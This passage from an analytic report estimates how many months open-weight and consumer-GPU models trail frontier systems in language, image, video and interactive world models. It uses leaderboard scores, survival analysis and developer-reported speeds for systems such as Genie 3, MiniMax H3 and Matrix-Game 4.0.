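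The same institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025, so by its tests the lag had narrowed. It warned that this result did not predict whether open models would soon repeat the large jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), then jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking. Epoch AI's October estimate of 6 to 7 months suggests that the narrowing had at least stopped, although it used a different index and a newer open model.

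The same open model can have a different lag on each measure, so a forecast that quotes a single lag for open models depends on the choice of measure. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). Its lag was about four months on AISI's short tasks and nearly seven on AISI's simulated attacks. On the ECI, it was 6.9 months, calculated by subtraction from the published scores.

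Nobody seems to have repeated the consumer-GPU estimate with 2026 models, though Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) restated it as a year or less. The ECI scores allow a rough update. The best-scoring model clearly under the 40-billion-parameter limit is Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, with 145.0 in April 2026. OpenAI's o3 first passed that score in April 2025, and K2 Thinking, which is far too large for a gaming card, passed it in November 2025. The release lag, from o3 to K2 Thinking, was therefore 6.7 months, and the hardware lag, from K2 Thinking to Qwen, was 5.2, for a total of 11.9 months.

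The total lag is more reliable than its division into two parts. Another large open model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, had come within a few hundredths of a point of the same level in September 2025, and counting it would change the two parts to 5.5 and 6.5 months. However, the total may be too long. Epoch AI says its collection of scores tends to underrepresent small open models, so a better one may be missing. On this evidence, the consumer-GPU lag for language models is closer to 12 months than to 6, and it has not obviously shortened since 2025.

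### Why measured lags tend to be too short

Developers of small models have a strong reason to train for the benchmarks people use to compare them. If a model does better on a benchmark than in use, the measured lag will be too short. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, released in August 2025, may be an example. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as o1-mini eleven months earlier, but 52% on MMLU-Pro, a level the frontier had passed seventeen months earlier. The difference may reflect training aimed at one benchmark, a real strength in science, or scores from different testers. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks and that the real-world lag may be somewhat longer than its figures. Edwards and Emberson point to evidence that open models do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see.

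Leaving out the levels that no open model has matched also makes the lag too short. These levels are censored observations, meaning that we know only a minimum for each lag. For example, frontier models set five ECI records from September 2024 to 1 July 2025. By the end of that period, open models had matched only the record set by o1-mini, after 4.3 months. A forecaster using only that lag would have expected an open model to reach o3's level by late August 2025, but none did until January 2026, after 9.4 months.

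By 1 September 2026 there were thirteen records. Open models had matched ten of them, after 3.8, 4.3, 5.7, 6.0, 7.2, 7.5, 7.6, 8.0, 8.2 and 9.4 months. The other three had gone unmatched for 2.8, 4.3 and 5.9 months. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, makes use of both groups. The estimated share of levels still unmatched after $t$ months is

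$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{1}{n_i}\right)$$

where $t_i$ is the lag of each match and $n_i$ the number of levels that had stayed unmatched for at least that long. An unmatched level counts in $n_i$ for as long as anyone has observed it and then drops out.

| Lag at the match | Levels still in the count | Share unmatched afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 months | 12 | 92% |
| 4.3 months | 11 | 83% |
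| 5.7 months | 9 | 74% |
| 6.0 months | 7 | 63% |
| 7.2 months | 6 | 53% |
| 7.5 months | 5 | 42% |

The estimated median is 7.5 months, the point at which the share falls below half. The median of the ten finished lags alone is 7.4, so the correction hardly matters once open models have matched most of the levels. It mattered a lot in July 2025. Two levels were then at least 4.3 months old, and open models had matched one of them, so the method would have put the chance of a match within 4.3 months at 50%, whereas the finished lags alone would have put it at 100%. The data on world models today are much closer to that early situation.

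The thirteen levels also provide less evidence than thirteen independent results would, because five open releases account for all ten matches, and Kimi K3 alone accounts for three. The method assumes that the unmatched levels will follow the same pattern as the earlier ones, but a change in licensing or in the pace of frontier progress could break that pattern. It also ignores the error in the scores. DeepSeek's May 2025 model came within 0.7 points of o1, well inside the error, and counting it as a match would cut the lag for o1's level from 7.2 months to 5.3.

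The survival estimate's median lag of 7.5 months is nearly twice the four months that Edwards and Emberson found, although both use the ECI. Edwards and Emberson started from an open model and looked back for the latest frontier model it might plausibly equal. The survival estimate starts from a frontier model and measures the time until an open one reaches its full score. Forecasting when an open model will match Genie 3 also starts from a frontier model, so the longer figure is the better guide.

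The last bias arises because frontier systems are finished before anyone outside sees them. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, commerce or competition, and that this can make the gap look smaller than it is. Laboratories usually keep the date they finished a model secret, but the delay between announcement and release gives some idea of the size of the bias. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. An open model matched it 9.4 months after the release, which was 13.2 months after the announcement, assuming that the announced version was as capable as the released one. Open developers hold models back too, so only the difference between their delay and that of the closed laboratories distorts the lag.

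This isn't a problem for a forecast that counts from a public event, as long as the past lags it relies on count from the same kind of event. Most of Epoch AI's lags start when customers can first use a model. The release lag for world models, as defined earlier, starts at the first public showing, and Google showed Genie 3 almost six months before giving subscribers access. Anyone who applies a language-model lag to Genie 3 therefore has to add those months or start the count in January 2026.

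## The lag for image and video generators

Language models provide the most data, but image and video generators are more closely related to world models. Developers of open world models usually adapt a pretrained video generator, known as the backbone, to respond to a player's controls, so a delay in open video generators also delays open world models. Image generators are less closely related than video generators, but their record goes back to 2022 and covers more releases.

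### What counts as a match

As with Genie, the best evidence that two generators are comparable comes from blind preference votes. Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the firm fits all the votes at once and gives each model a score on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A model that scores $d$ points below another should win a share

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

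of the votes between them. That is 36% for a model 100 points behind and 45% for one 35 points behind. The questions about Genie 3 and Genie 4 set the bar at 45%, so an open generator within 35 points of a closed one would pass the equivalent test. A stricter rule waits for an equal or higher score.

Elo scores can only be compared within one leaderboard. Artificial Analysis keeps separate pools of votes for clips with and without sound, and it has changed the reference model that fixes the scale. The "±" figures below are 95% intervals, which may be slightly too narrow because the calculation treats every vote as independent. For video, voters judge finished clips of about ten seconds, so the scores don't measure control or memory.

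### Images

The scores and release months below come from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* as of 29 September 2026. The lags were calculated for this report by subtracting release months.

| Closed system | Released | Score | First open model within 35 points | Lag | First open model with an equal score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | Sep 2022 | 542 ± 11 | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dec 2022 | 3 months | the same | 3 months |
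| DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) | Sep 2023 | 776 ± 8 | Playground v2.5, Feb 2024 | 5 months | the same | 5 months |
| Midjourney v6 | Dec 2023 | 874 ± 8 | FLUX.1 dev, Aug 2024 | 8 months | Infinity 8B, Feb 2025 | 14 months |
| Imagen 3 v002 (Google) | Dec 2024 | 915 ± 9 | Qwen Image, Aug 2025 | 8 months | HunyuanImage 3.0, Sep 2025 | 9 months |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | Apr 2025 | 1010 ± 9 | FLUX.2 dev, Nov 2025 | 7 months | Ideogram 4.0, Jun 2026 | 14 months |
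| Seedream 4.0 (ByteDance) | Sep 2025 | 1028 ± 9 | FLUX.2 dev, Nov 2025 | 2 months | Qwen-Image-2.1, Sep 2026 | 12 months |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | Nov 2025 | 1100 ± 8 | none | over 10 months | none | over 10 months |

Stable Diffusion matched DALL-E 2 in the votes in December 2022, with version 2.1. People often say it caught up in August, four months after OpenAI first showed DALL-E 2, but even version 1.5, from October, scored 455 ± 13 and would win only about 38% of votes against DALL-E 2. Version 2.1 came eight months after the first showing and three months after OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone. For world models, the release lag is counted from the first showing.

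Under the stricter rule, the lag grew from 3–5 months for the first two systems to 9–14 months for the next four. Under the 35-point rule, it showed no steady trend until Nano Banana Pro.

The lag depends as much on the choice of arena as on the choice of rule. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* reproduces the February 2026 scores of a rival site, LM Arena. HunyuanImage 3.0 scored 1151 ± 3 there and GPT Image 1 scored 1115 ± 3, which cuts the lag for GPT Image 1 from 14 months to 5. Part of the difference may come from settings, since Artificial Analysis tested GPT Image 1 at high quality. Both arenas put Nano Banana Pro well ahead of the best open model, by 82 points on LM Arena in February and still by 65 on Artificial Analysis' board in September, when OpenAI's newest model was 160 ahead. The lag for images has therefore probably grown since late 2025, but the evidence for earlier growth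 is mixed.

The Imagen 3 row also gives a rough hardware lag. HunyuanImage 3.0 is far too large for a gaming card. The much smaller FLUX.2 klein 9B, from January 2026, also passed Imagen 3, with a score of 941 ± 8. According to a guide from the University of Virginia, the klein models make a picture in under a second on consumer GPUs. The total lag for Imagen 3 was therefore at most 13 months, of which the hardware lag was at most 4.

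### Video, with and without sound

Votes on video are harder to assemble into one table, because no single board covers the whole period.

| Closed system | Date | Open-weight model | Weights out | Scores, closed then open | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora (OpenAI) | shown Feb 2024, released Dec 2024 | HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | Dec 2024 | no votes | 10 months from showing, none from release |
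| Sora | as above | Wan2.2 A14B (Alibaba) | Jul 2025 | 1071 ± 14, 1130 ± 15 | 17 months from showing, 7 from release |
| Veo 2 (Google) | Dec 2024 | HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Nov 2025 | 1165 ± 16, 1171 ± 16 | 11 months |
| Veo 3, with sound (Google) | May 2025 | MiniMax H3 | Jul 2026 | Veo 3.1 as stand-in: 1084 ± 7, 1184 ± 9 | 14 months |
| Seedance 2.0, with sound (ByteDance) | Mar 2026 | MiniMax H3 | Jul 2026 | 1191 ± 7, 1184 ± 9 | 4 months |
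| Seedance 2.5, with sound (ByteDance) | Jul 2026 | MiniMax H3 | Jul 2026 | 1138 ± 17, 1140 ± 16 | none |

The scores for Sora and Veo 2 are LM Arena's text-to-video results from February 2026. The scores for H3 come from two Artificial Analysis leaderboards on which models animate a still image and add sound. These are the *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, from 24 August 2026, and *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, from 26 October.

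Sora's lag depends on which open model counts as its match. Wan2.2 is the earliest open model that votes on LM Arena put level with Sora, but LM Arena's list includes neither the first HunyuanVideo nor Wan2.1. In March 2025, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) listed HunyuanVideo with Sora and Veo 2 among the state-of-the-art generators. This is weak evidence that they were equal, because the same paper reported that the usual measures were close to saturation. Alibaba's own comparison of Wan2.2 with Sora is also weak evidence. *Deeplearning.ai*'s *Mixture of Video Experts* notes that the company had not explained how its benchmark worked. Tencent released HunyuanVideo six days before OpenAI opened Sora to the public. If HunyuanVideo was Sora's equal, the lag was about ten months from Sora's first showing and zero from its public release.

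The lag for Veo 2 also varies with the task. On LM Arena's image-to-video board, Wan2.2 scored 1167 ± 9 and Veo 2 scored 1164 ± 15, so the lag there is 7 months rather than 11. Most world models start from an image, so the 7-month lag may be more relevant.

The boards that rank H3 don't include Veo 3, but they do include its successor, Veo 3.1. On LM Arena, Veo 3.1 with sound scored 1370 ± 14 against 1340 ± 12 for Veo 3, so H3, which beats Veo 3.1 by 100 points, has very likely passed Veo 3 too. No earlier open model seems to have come close. The best on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* in June 2026 was LTX-2.3 Fast, from the Israeli company Lightricks. It was 118 points behind Veo 3.1, which means it would win about a third of the votes between them. MAGI-2 Preview, an open model from Sand.ai, also passed Veo 3.1 that summer, scoring 1100 ± 7 on the August board.

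Sound does not appear to have lagged much longer than the picture. In June 2026, the best open model with sound trailed Kling 3.0, a strong closed generator, by 117 points and the leading model by 235. Without sound, the gaps were 116 and 223. Nor had any open model on LM Arena matched Veo 3's silent pictures by February 2026, nine months after its release. An open model with sound of any quality came sooner. Aigazine reports that Lightricks opened the weights of LTX-2 some time after launching it in November 2025, and by February the model was on LM Arena's list. (Artificial Analysis dates LTX-2 to October, a reminder that a board's release month can precede the weights.)

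Until July 2026, the lag for video looked long and was still growing, since no open model with sound had matched Veo 3 in over a year. H3 then ended several lags, but these should count as only one piece of evidence that the lag has shrunk, because they all depend on one company's decision. Still, the change was large. On the October board, H3 was level with FLUX 3 Max, a closed model released that month, so no closed model there was clearly ahead three months after H3's release.

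The downloadable model may be somewhat worse than its score suggests. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking* reports that MiniMax withheld the module that produces 2K resolution and the one that converts prompts and reference material into a structured form. The October board tested H3 at 768p, the highest resolution a local copy can produce. But Artificial Analysis generally tests models through online services, which may include the withheld prompt module.

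### What a world model inherits from its backbone

A team that adapts an existing generator cannot finish before that generator exists:

$$T_{\text{world}} \geq T_{\text{backbone}} + A$$

Here, $T_{\text{backbone}}$ is the first date on which the team can download a backbone good enough and small enough for its purpose, and $A$ is the time the adaptation takes. If no suitable backbone appears, better adaptation methods don't help much.

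A world model adapted from a video generator inherits the generator's knowledge as well as its appearance. He et al. attribute a generator's ability to imitate things such as moving fluids to large-scale training on varied video. Adapting the generator takes far less training. *minWM* (2026), an open toolkit for turning video generators into world models, converted the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 in about 11,000 training steps of 32 clips each. The training taught the model to follow camera movements, generate in chunks and use only four denoising steps.

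A better backbone can shorten the release lag but lengthen the hardware lag if it is larger, because the converted model keeps the backbone's size. With the same recipe, the Wan2.1 version took 1.1 seconds to produce its first frames on one data-centre GPU, excluding encoding and decoding, while the version built on the 8-billion-parameter HunyuanVideo 1.5 took 3.4 seconds.

This trade-off is much sharper for H3, which has 33 billion parameters. They take up 66 GB at two bytes each, about twice the memory of an RTX 5090. vLLM's *MiniMax H3* lists a fast variant that makes 15 seconds of 768p video with sound in 10.8 seconds, but on eight of NVIDIA's B300 data-centre GPUs. It also finishes the whole clip before anyone could steer it.

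This helps explain why world models for home computers still use older backbones. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian et al., 2026) started from the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2, although that model was more than a year old and H3 was already available. The resulting system runs on one RTX 5090. The paper compares it with StreamRender-H3, which, judging by its name, uses the larger H3 backbone, and lists that system on eight GB200 data-centre chips. Open developers now have a backbone near the frontier and several that suit a gaming card, but none that clearly meets both conditions.

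Code-defined worlds such as Matrix-Game 4.0 reduce this dependence, because the backbone mainly has to render images. Zhang and colleagues argue that video generators behave more like renderers, and that much of their apparent intelligence comes from the language models attached to them. If they are right, an old backbone may limit a code-defined world less than a pure world model. A pure world model meant to match Genie 3 would still need a small backbone that produces better images and models motion more accurately.

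### Why developers release weights, and why they stop

MiniMax said it released H3's weights to support the open-source community, get the model working on more kinds of AI hardware, and let users build their own versions. It also pointed out that closed models had long dominated video. Free weights are a way to attract developers who would otherwise use a competitor's service, and MiniMax can still sell what it kept back, including 2K output.

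H3 is open-weight, but its licence restricts who may use it and where. According to The Decoder, only companies with less than $20 million in revenue may use it commercially. The licence also excludes users in the EU, the UK, South Korea and the US unless they obtain separate permission. In its *Q&A About License*, MiniMax cites unsettled regulation and, for the US, a copyright dispute with Hollywood studios. The company still offers its online service worldwide because it can enforce safeguards on its own servers. Tencent had already excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from HunyuanVideo's licence, whereas Alibaba released Wan2.1 and Wan2.2 under Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use.

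Alibaba appears to have closed its later Wan models. Artificial Analysis labels neither Wan 2.6 nor Wan 2.7 as open. Wan 3.0, which was level with H3 in October, is missing in late November from both of Artificial Analysis' leaderboards for open models with sound, *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* (clips made from text) and *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* (clips made from images). Alibaba has also been selective with its image models, releasing the weights of Qwen-Image-2.1 in September 2026, two months after launching the closed Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, which scores 53 points higher.

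A promise to open a model is weak evidence too. In June 2026, RCTV reported that the website for HappyHorse-1.0, Alibaba's leading video model at the time, called it fully open-sourced although the weights were still pending. The model did not appear on either November board.

These cases support the argument that companies will stop releasing open models. They open their models to gain attention, then close them once they have something people will pay for. Lawsuits and regulation also make it riskier to release the weights of video models. There are also few strong open models. On the November text-to-video board, H3 scored 1159 ± 13 and Lightricks' best model scored 939 ± 14. The only entry between them was Pika H3 Flex, whose name suggests that it derives from H3.

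Changes in ownership may further reduce the supply of open models. In 2026, AMD made a deal with World Labs, and Amazon was reported to be in talks with Decart, which had released the small version of Oasis. The effect probably depends on the buyer, because a chip maker benefits when people run models on their own hardware, while a cloud company earns more when they rent its servers.

The opposing argument is that only one capable developer has to release a model. Suppose six companies each have a 25% chance of opening a frontier-class video model in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will is $1 - 0.75^6$, or 82%. The real chance is lower if one court ruling or law could stop them all, but competition has so far kept bringing in new suppliers. Seven developers have held the record for open image models since 2022. Ideogram opened version 4.0 after keeping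 earlier versions closed, and MiniMax opened H3 after keeping its Hailuo models closed. NVIDIA, which profits when others need more chips, also publishes open image and video models. The leader among closed systems changes too, which gives former leaders a reason to change strategy. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* describes ByteDance taking the lead in video while OpenAI retreated.

Going by their record, companies seem more likely to keep releasing open models than to stop permanently, though the releases may be irregular, carry narrower licences, and often be weaker than what the same company sells. Size may be the larger problem for home users. The main FLUX models grew from 12 to 32 billion parameters in one generation, and MiniMax names further scaling as a way to improve H3's successors. If releases stopped now, developers would still have H3 and could try to shrink it for a gaming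 card. A halt would therefore push back forecasts for matching Genie 4 or later systems more than those for matching Genie 3, unless matching Genie 3 turns out to require a better backbone than H3.

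## How far open and local world models trail the frontier

Within a year of Genie 3 first being shown in August 2025, models running on a single gaming card had matched its resolution, its frame rate and probably its length of play, if their developers' figures are right. None of them matches all three, and nobody has yet shown a model on a gaming card whose memory of places lasts as long as Genie 3's.

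### The record since August 2025

The table covers the main open-weight models, the main systems that run on one gaming card, and RTFM, a closed research preview from the start-up World Labs. All speeds and latencies are the developers' own figures, and no outsider seems to have checked them on a gaming card. A dash means there is no firm figure.

| System and date | Weights | Hardware | Resolution | Throughput | Latency | Coherent play | Range of worlds |
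|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-Game 2.0 (Skywork), Aug 2025 | open | one H100 | 360p | 25 FPS | – | about 1 minute | mainly games |
| Hunyuan-GameCraft (Tencent), Aug 2025 | open | data-centre GPUs | 720p | 6.6 FPS | – | – | games |
| RTFM (World Labs), Oct 2025 | closed | one H100 | – | live | – | – | scenes from images |
| HY-WorldPlay (Tencent), Dec 2025 | open | data-centre GPUs | 720p | 24 FPS | – | about 1 minute | general |
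| Waypoint-1 (Overworld), Jan 2026 | open | one RTX 5090 | – | 30 FPS | – | – | mainly games |
| LingBot-World (Robbyant), Jan 2026 | open | data-centre GPUs | 480p to 720p | 16 FPS | under 1 s | minutes | general |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 (Skywork), Apr 2026 | open | data-centre GPUs | 720p | live | – | about 1 minute | general |
| Waypoint-1.5 (Overworld), Apr 2026 | open | gaming cards | 720p | 60 FPS | – | – | first-person scenes |
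| DreamForge-World 0.1, 2026 | closed | one RTX 4090 | 832 × 480 | 14–15 FPS | – | best in the first minute | from text, image or video |
| ABot-World-0, Jul 2026 | unconfirmed | one RTX 5090 | 1280 × 704 | 12.4–15.8 FPS | 1.2 s | an hour, shown in stills | general |
| Matrix-Game 3.5, Aug 2026 | open | one H100 | 1280 × 704 | up to 20 FPS | – | about 1 minute | games and real places |
| WorldPlay2, 2026 | – | eight H20s | – | about 16 FPS | – | – | – |
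| Matrix-Game 4.0 (Skywork), autumn 2026 | open | one RTX 5090 | 864 × 480 | 57–83 FPS | 112 ms | 40 seconds tested | one model per game |

The months for the two Waypoint models come from the reference list of *Fewer, Better Frames* (2026).

Hardware requirements have not fallen steadily, because some teams build for one card while others use data-centre hardware. WorldPlay2 needs eight H20 data-centre chips to reach 16 FPS. *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026) describes live play at 720p with a 5-billion-parameter model, and also a 28-billion-parameter version that produces better motion and handles more kinds of scene. Developers targeting gaming cards often start from a smaller backbone, so a forecaster who follows only the best open models will miss much of their work.

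### What Waypoint-1.5 gives up for speed

Overworld says its Waypoint 1.5 model generates 720p video at 60 FPS on gaming cards. That is two and a half times Genie 3's frame rate. *WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best outside evidence of what the model lacks. It compares several world models with the game engine Unity by playing the same sequences of actions in each. It ran the open models on A100s, which are older data-centre GPUs, so it doesn't test the 60 FPS claim.

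Waypoint-1.5 lets the player control only a first-person camera, so Hu and colleagues left it out of their tests of mechanics and physical causality, which require more control. Hu and colleagues, who ran the model, also report that it has no text channel. *DreamForge-World 0.1 Preview*, which compares models using public descriptions, instead lists it as accepting new prompts during play. It also lists Waypoint-1.5 as having no memory of places.

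It did better on camera control. In the two scenes where Hu and colleagues measured this, its motion errors relative to Unity were 0.50 and 0.51 (lower is better). Project Genie, the public service built on Genie 3, had errors of 0.55 and 0.44 in the same scenes, and the much larger LingBot-World had 0.16 and 0.34.

In one lighting test, the camera moves through a sunlit scene and software works out the sun's direction from each object's shadow. In a consistent world, all the shadows would give the same direction. Waypoint-1.5 generated the smoothest and most stable shadows of the six models, but the directions disagreed by 98 degrees on average, the worst result. The others ranged from 59 to 77 degrees. A player might not notice at first that the scene makes no physical sense, because each part of the picture holds steady.

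### What ABot-World-0 shows about long play

ABot-World-0 comes closer to a local version of Genie 3. *Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* (2026) describes the model, which has 5 billion parameters and accepts keyboard commands for walking around a scene or moving a character. It learned from commercial games, simulations and internet video. It ran out of memory on the RTX 5090 with its original video decoder, but it fit with a lighter one and ran at 9.1 FPS. Quantization then raised the rate to between 12.4 and 15.8 FPS, depending mainly on the number of bits used for each value. Memory use peaked at about 19 GiB at most in these quantized settings. The fastest setting reaches about two thirds of Genie 3's frame rate.

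The model generates twelve frames per chunk, which accounts for most of its 1.2-second latency. That latency is well over the half-second limit in the question about matching Genie 3 and slightly over the one-second limit in the loosest question.

The developers' most striking claim is that the model can run for about a day. They show four runs of that length and five of an hour each. They trained the model on its own long outputs and corrected it with a teacher that sees longer stretches of video. Over 60 seconds, the final version degraded less than one whose teacher saw shorter stretches, which grew blurrier, more saturated and more repetitive in the second half.

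They present these long runs as strips of still frames. The stills are good evidence that the picture doesn't freeze or dissolve into noise, as it did within a minute in earlier models. They can't show whether the controls worked throughout or whether a player who turned back would find the same street. There is reason to doubt that the street would be the same, because ABot-World-0 keeps only the most recent frames in its cache. This makes endless play possible, but it leaves no record of places the player left long ago. For third-person play, the model also keeps reference images of the character, which preserve the character's appearance but not the surroundings.

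DreamForge-World, which runs on an older card, the RTX 4090, has the same weakness. When the camera turns away and back, new trees stand where there were none. Its developers adapted a 1.3-billion-parameter backbone with only 64 hours of selected footage, and with 8-bit numbers and a light decoder it uses about 4 GB of the card's memory. Players can trigger events by typing them during play, such as a tsunami reaching a quiet coast. The developers haven't released the weights, so the system shows what the card can run but doesn't count as an open release that ends a lag.

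### How Matrix-Game 4.0 uses a game engine

In Matrix-Game 4.0, Zhang and colleagues took most of the difficulty away from the video model by adding a small game engine. A player's key press goes to the engine, which updates positions, health, ammunition and collisions in ordinary code, then draws a crude version of the scene. The sky is black, the ground is a grey checkerboard, buildings are plain boxes, trees are cylinders topped with spheres, and people are figures made of blocks.

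The video model receives this sketch and a caption, which a template fills in from the engine's list of visible objects. It turns the boxes into stone walls and thatched houses and adds light, smoke and texture. A language model can also rewrite the code when the player asks for something new. In one example, it turned a driving game into a pursuit in which the player must stay close to a target car for five seconds.

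The sketch already fixes where everything is, so the model has much less to work out than one that must invent the next view. This is probably why one or two denoising steps are enough. The model also works in short chunks of four frames. With one step, a chunk takes 48 milliseconds, which gives

$$\frac{4}{0.048} \approx 83 \text{ FPS}$$

on one RTX 5090. The measured delay from key press to picture is 112 milliseconds, a little over two chunk times. Zhang and colleagues also report 67 FPS on an RTX 5080 and 58 FPS on an RTX 5070 Ti, both with 16 GB of memory, when the caption stays fixed.

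These headline speeds are for the one-step version. The 40-second runs that Zhang and colleagues use to show picture quality took two steps per chunk, which lowers the rate to 57 FPS. The difference is small, but the demonstrated picture quality and the reported latency come from different settings.

The narrow range of worlds is a much bigger limitation. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate video model for each game, using 290 to 643 hours of paired footage that shows the same scene once as boxes and once in full detail. Someone had to build the detailed world before the model could learn to render it. The test clips came from recording sessions left out of training, but they showed the same castle, desert and city. A player can change the rules and rearrange the scene, but can't give the system a photograph of a new place, such as a harbour, and explore it.

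Zhang and colleagues compared the system with four others that also generate video from code or a structured world.

| System | Latency | Resolution | Hardware | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model, streaming version | about 10.2 s | 1344 × 768 | one H200 | code and adapter weights |
| Magpie | about 1.55 s | 1280 × 768 | one H100 | sample data only |
| AgentGarten | about 878 ms | 832 × 480 | one H100 | renderer code and weights |
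| StreamRender-H3 | about 517 ms | 1344 × 768 | eight GB200s | code, weights and racing game |
| Matrix-Game 4.0 | 112 ms | 864 × 480 | one RTX 5090 | code and weights |

Only Magpie's and Matrix-Game 4.0's latencies are measured end to end. For the other three, Zhang and colleagues doubled the time for one chunk, which approximates the longest wait a player would face. The same rule would give Matrix-Game 4.0 about 96 milliseconds, less than its measured delay, so it doesn't put the rivals at an unfair disadvantage.

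The comparison is less even because three of the rivals generate about two and a half times as many pixels per frame as Matrix-Game 4.0. AgentGarten is the fairest comparison because its frames are only slightly smaller. It renders 16 frames in 439 milliseconds, or 36 FPS, on a data-centre GPU. Its latency is nearly eight times that of Matrix-Game 4.0, partly because its chunks are four times as long. A code-defined world can still be slow to respond. More than half of Magpie's delay comes from its game engine, which takes 0.83 seconds to prepare a chunk before the video model starts.

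More systems are adopting this approach. EdenLive turns a game program's output into detailed frames, using a model with four denoising steps. Zhang and colleagues report that AlayaRenderer-Flash does similar work at 31.5 FPS on one H200. Of the systems they compare, however, only Matrix-Game 4.0 runs on a consumer GPU.

### The lags from Genie 3

Each lag below is the number of months from August 2025 to the model's release month. Each row covers only the ability it names. Code-defined worlds do not count.

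| Ability of Genie 3 | First open match | Release lag | First match on one gaming card | Hardware lag | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720p, live | HY-WorldPlay, Dec 2025 | 4 months | Waypoint-1.5, Apr 2026 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 24 FPS, at any resolution | Matrix-Game 2.0, Aug 2025 | none | Waypoint-1, Jan 2026 | 5 months | 5 months |
| A few minutes of coherent play | LingBot-World, Jan 2026 | 5 months | ABot-World-0, Jul 2026 | 6 months | 11 months |
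| Worlds of almost any kind | LingBot-World, Jan 2026 | 5 months | ABot-World-0, Jul 2026 | 6 months | 11 months |
| Memory of places for up to a minute | none shown | over 16 months | none shown | unknown | over 16 months |

Frame rate was the easiest to match because a developer can raise it by generating smaller pictures. Matrix-Game 2.0 passed 24 FPS the same month Genie 3 was announced, but at 360p.

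How the resolution lag divides into release lag and hardware lag depends on whether HY-WorldPlay counts as a 720p model. Tencent presented it as one, but *Matrix-Game 3.5* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 480p in its tests. If it doesn't count, the first open model to match the frontier's resolution is Matrix-Game 3.0, in April 2026. The release lag is then eight months and the hardware lag zero, but the total is still eight months. For language models, too, the total lag was more certain than its parts.

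The two 11-month lags are provisional because both end with ABot-World-0, which counts only if its weights are available to download. The lag for coherent play also relies on the developers' stills. The evidence for LingBot-World's range is better. Hu and colleagues scored how well each model's scenes fit their descriptions and found no statistically significant difference between LingBot-World and Project Genie.

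ABot-World-0 and Matrix-Game 3.5 generate 704 lines rather than 720. That is about 2% fewer pixels, which wouldn't matter to players, but read strictly, a question that requires at least 1280 by 720 would exclude both models unless upscaling counts.

Memory is the only ability in the table with no accepted open match on any hardware. Matrix-Game 3.5 is the strongest candidate. It estimates the depth of each frame it has generated, cuts the frame into small patches and places the patches in a shared 3D space. When the player looks back at a place already seen, the system finds the patches visible from the new viewpoint and discards those hidden behind something nearer. It gives the rest to the video model, which uses them as a guide and fills in whatever is missing. The system leaves moving people and cars out of this store, because a pedestrian could otherwise reappear as several ghost copies.

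Qian and colleagues, using one H100, show scenes that look much the same after a minute. If a fair test confirmed this, the release lag for memory would be about 12 months. The system should probably count as a pure world model even though ordinary code manages its memory store, because the code only retrieves what the model generated and contains no rules about what happens in the world.

The lags for language models are mostly measured from public release. Measured the same way, from Genie 3's public release in January 2026, the total lag for world models is 3 months for resolution and 6 months for coherent play and range, well below the roughly 12 months for language models on gaming cards. This does not necessarily mean that world models are spreading faster, because the language-model lag compares scores on a test, while most of the world-model lags compare figures that developers chose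 to publish.

Nor can anyone average the rows to estimate when one model will match Genie 3 in full. One model needs every ability at once, so

$$L_{\text{all}} \geq \max(L_{\text{resolution}},\, L_{\text{throughput}},\, L_{\text{play}},\, L_{\text{range}},\, L_{\text{memory}})$$

The full lag is therefore already over 16 months as of early December 2026. It will probably exceed the longest lag in any single row, because the abilities must share the same computing time. In Matrix-Game 3.5, for example, remembered patches and other context can make the training sequence about 2.3 times as long. ABot-World-0 doesn't store patches like this and still runs below 24 FPS on the reference card.

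### Matching the figures without matching the quality

The main objection to these lag estimates is that resolution, frame rate and length of play are poor measures of quality. *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (November 2026) says that many world models still struggle to generate long, detailed and consistent play in real time, and that those that run live often allow only simple interactions.

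Published quality scores do not fully answer the objection, because they are often for a slower version of the model. Qian and colleagues compared seven open setups on one-minute videos. On the simpler camera routes, LingBot-World held its image quality best, scoring 73.5 in the first ten seconds and 73.4 in the last ten, while HY-WorldPlay fell from 70.1 to 46.5. But the version of LingBot-World they tested took about 100 minutes on eight H100s to make each one-minute video. Matrix-Game 3.5 was also scored on this test before distillation, the training that makes it fast enough to play. Its developers show long runs from the fast version, but the scores are not for that version.

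Few tests compare open models with Google's. The largest set of results comes from Hu and colleagues, and some of it is shown below. They tested Project Genie, which may differ from the Genie 3 that Google first demonstrated.

| Test | Project Genie | LingBot-World | HY-WorldPlay | Matrix-Game 3.0 | Waypoint-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scene stays in view | 96% | 100% | 74% | 14% | 100% |
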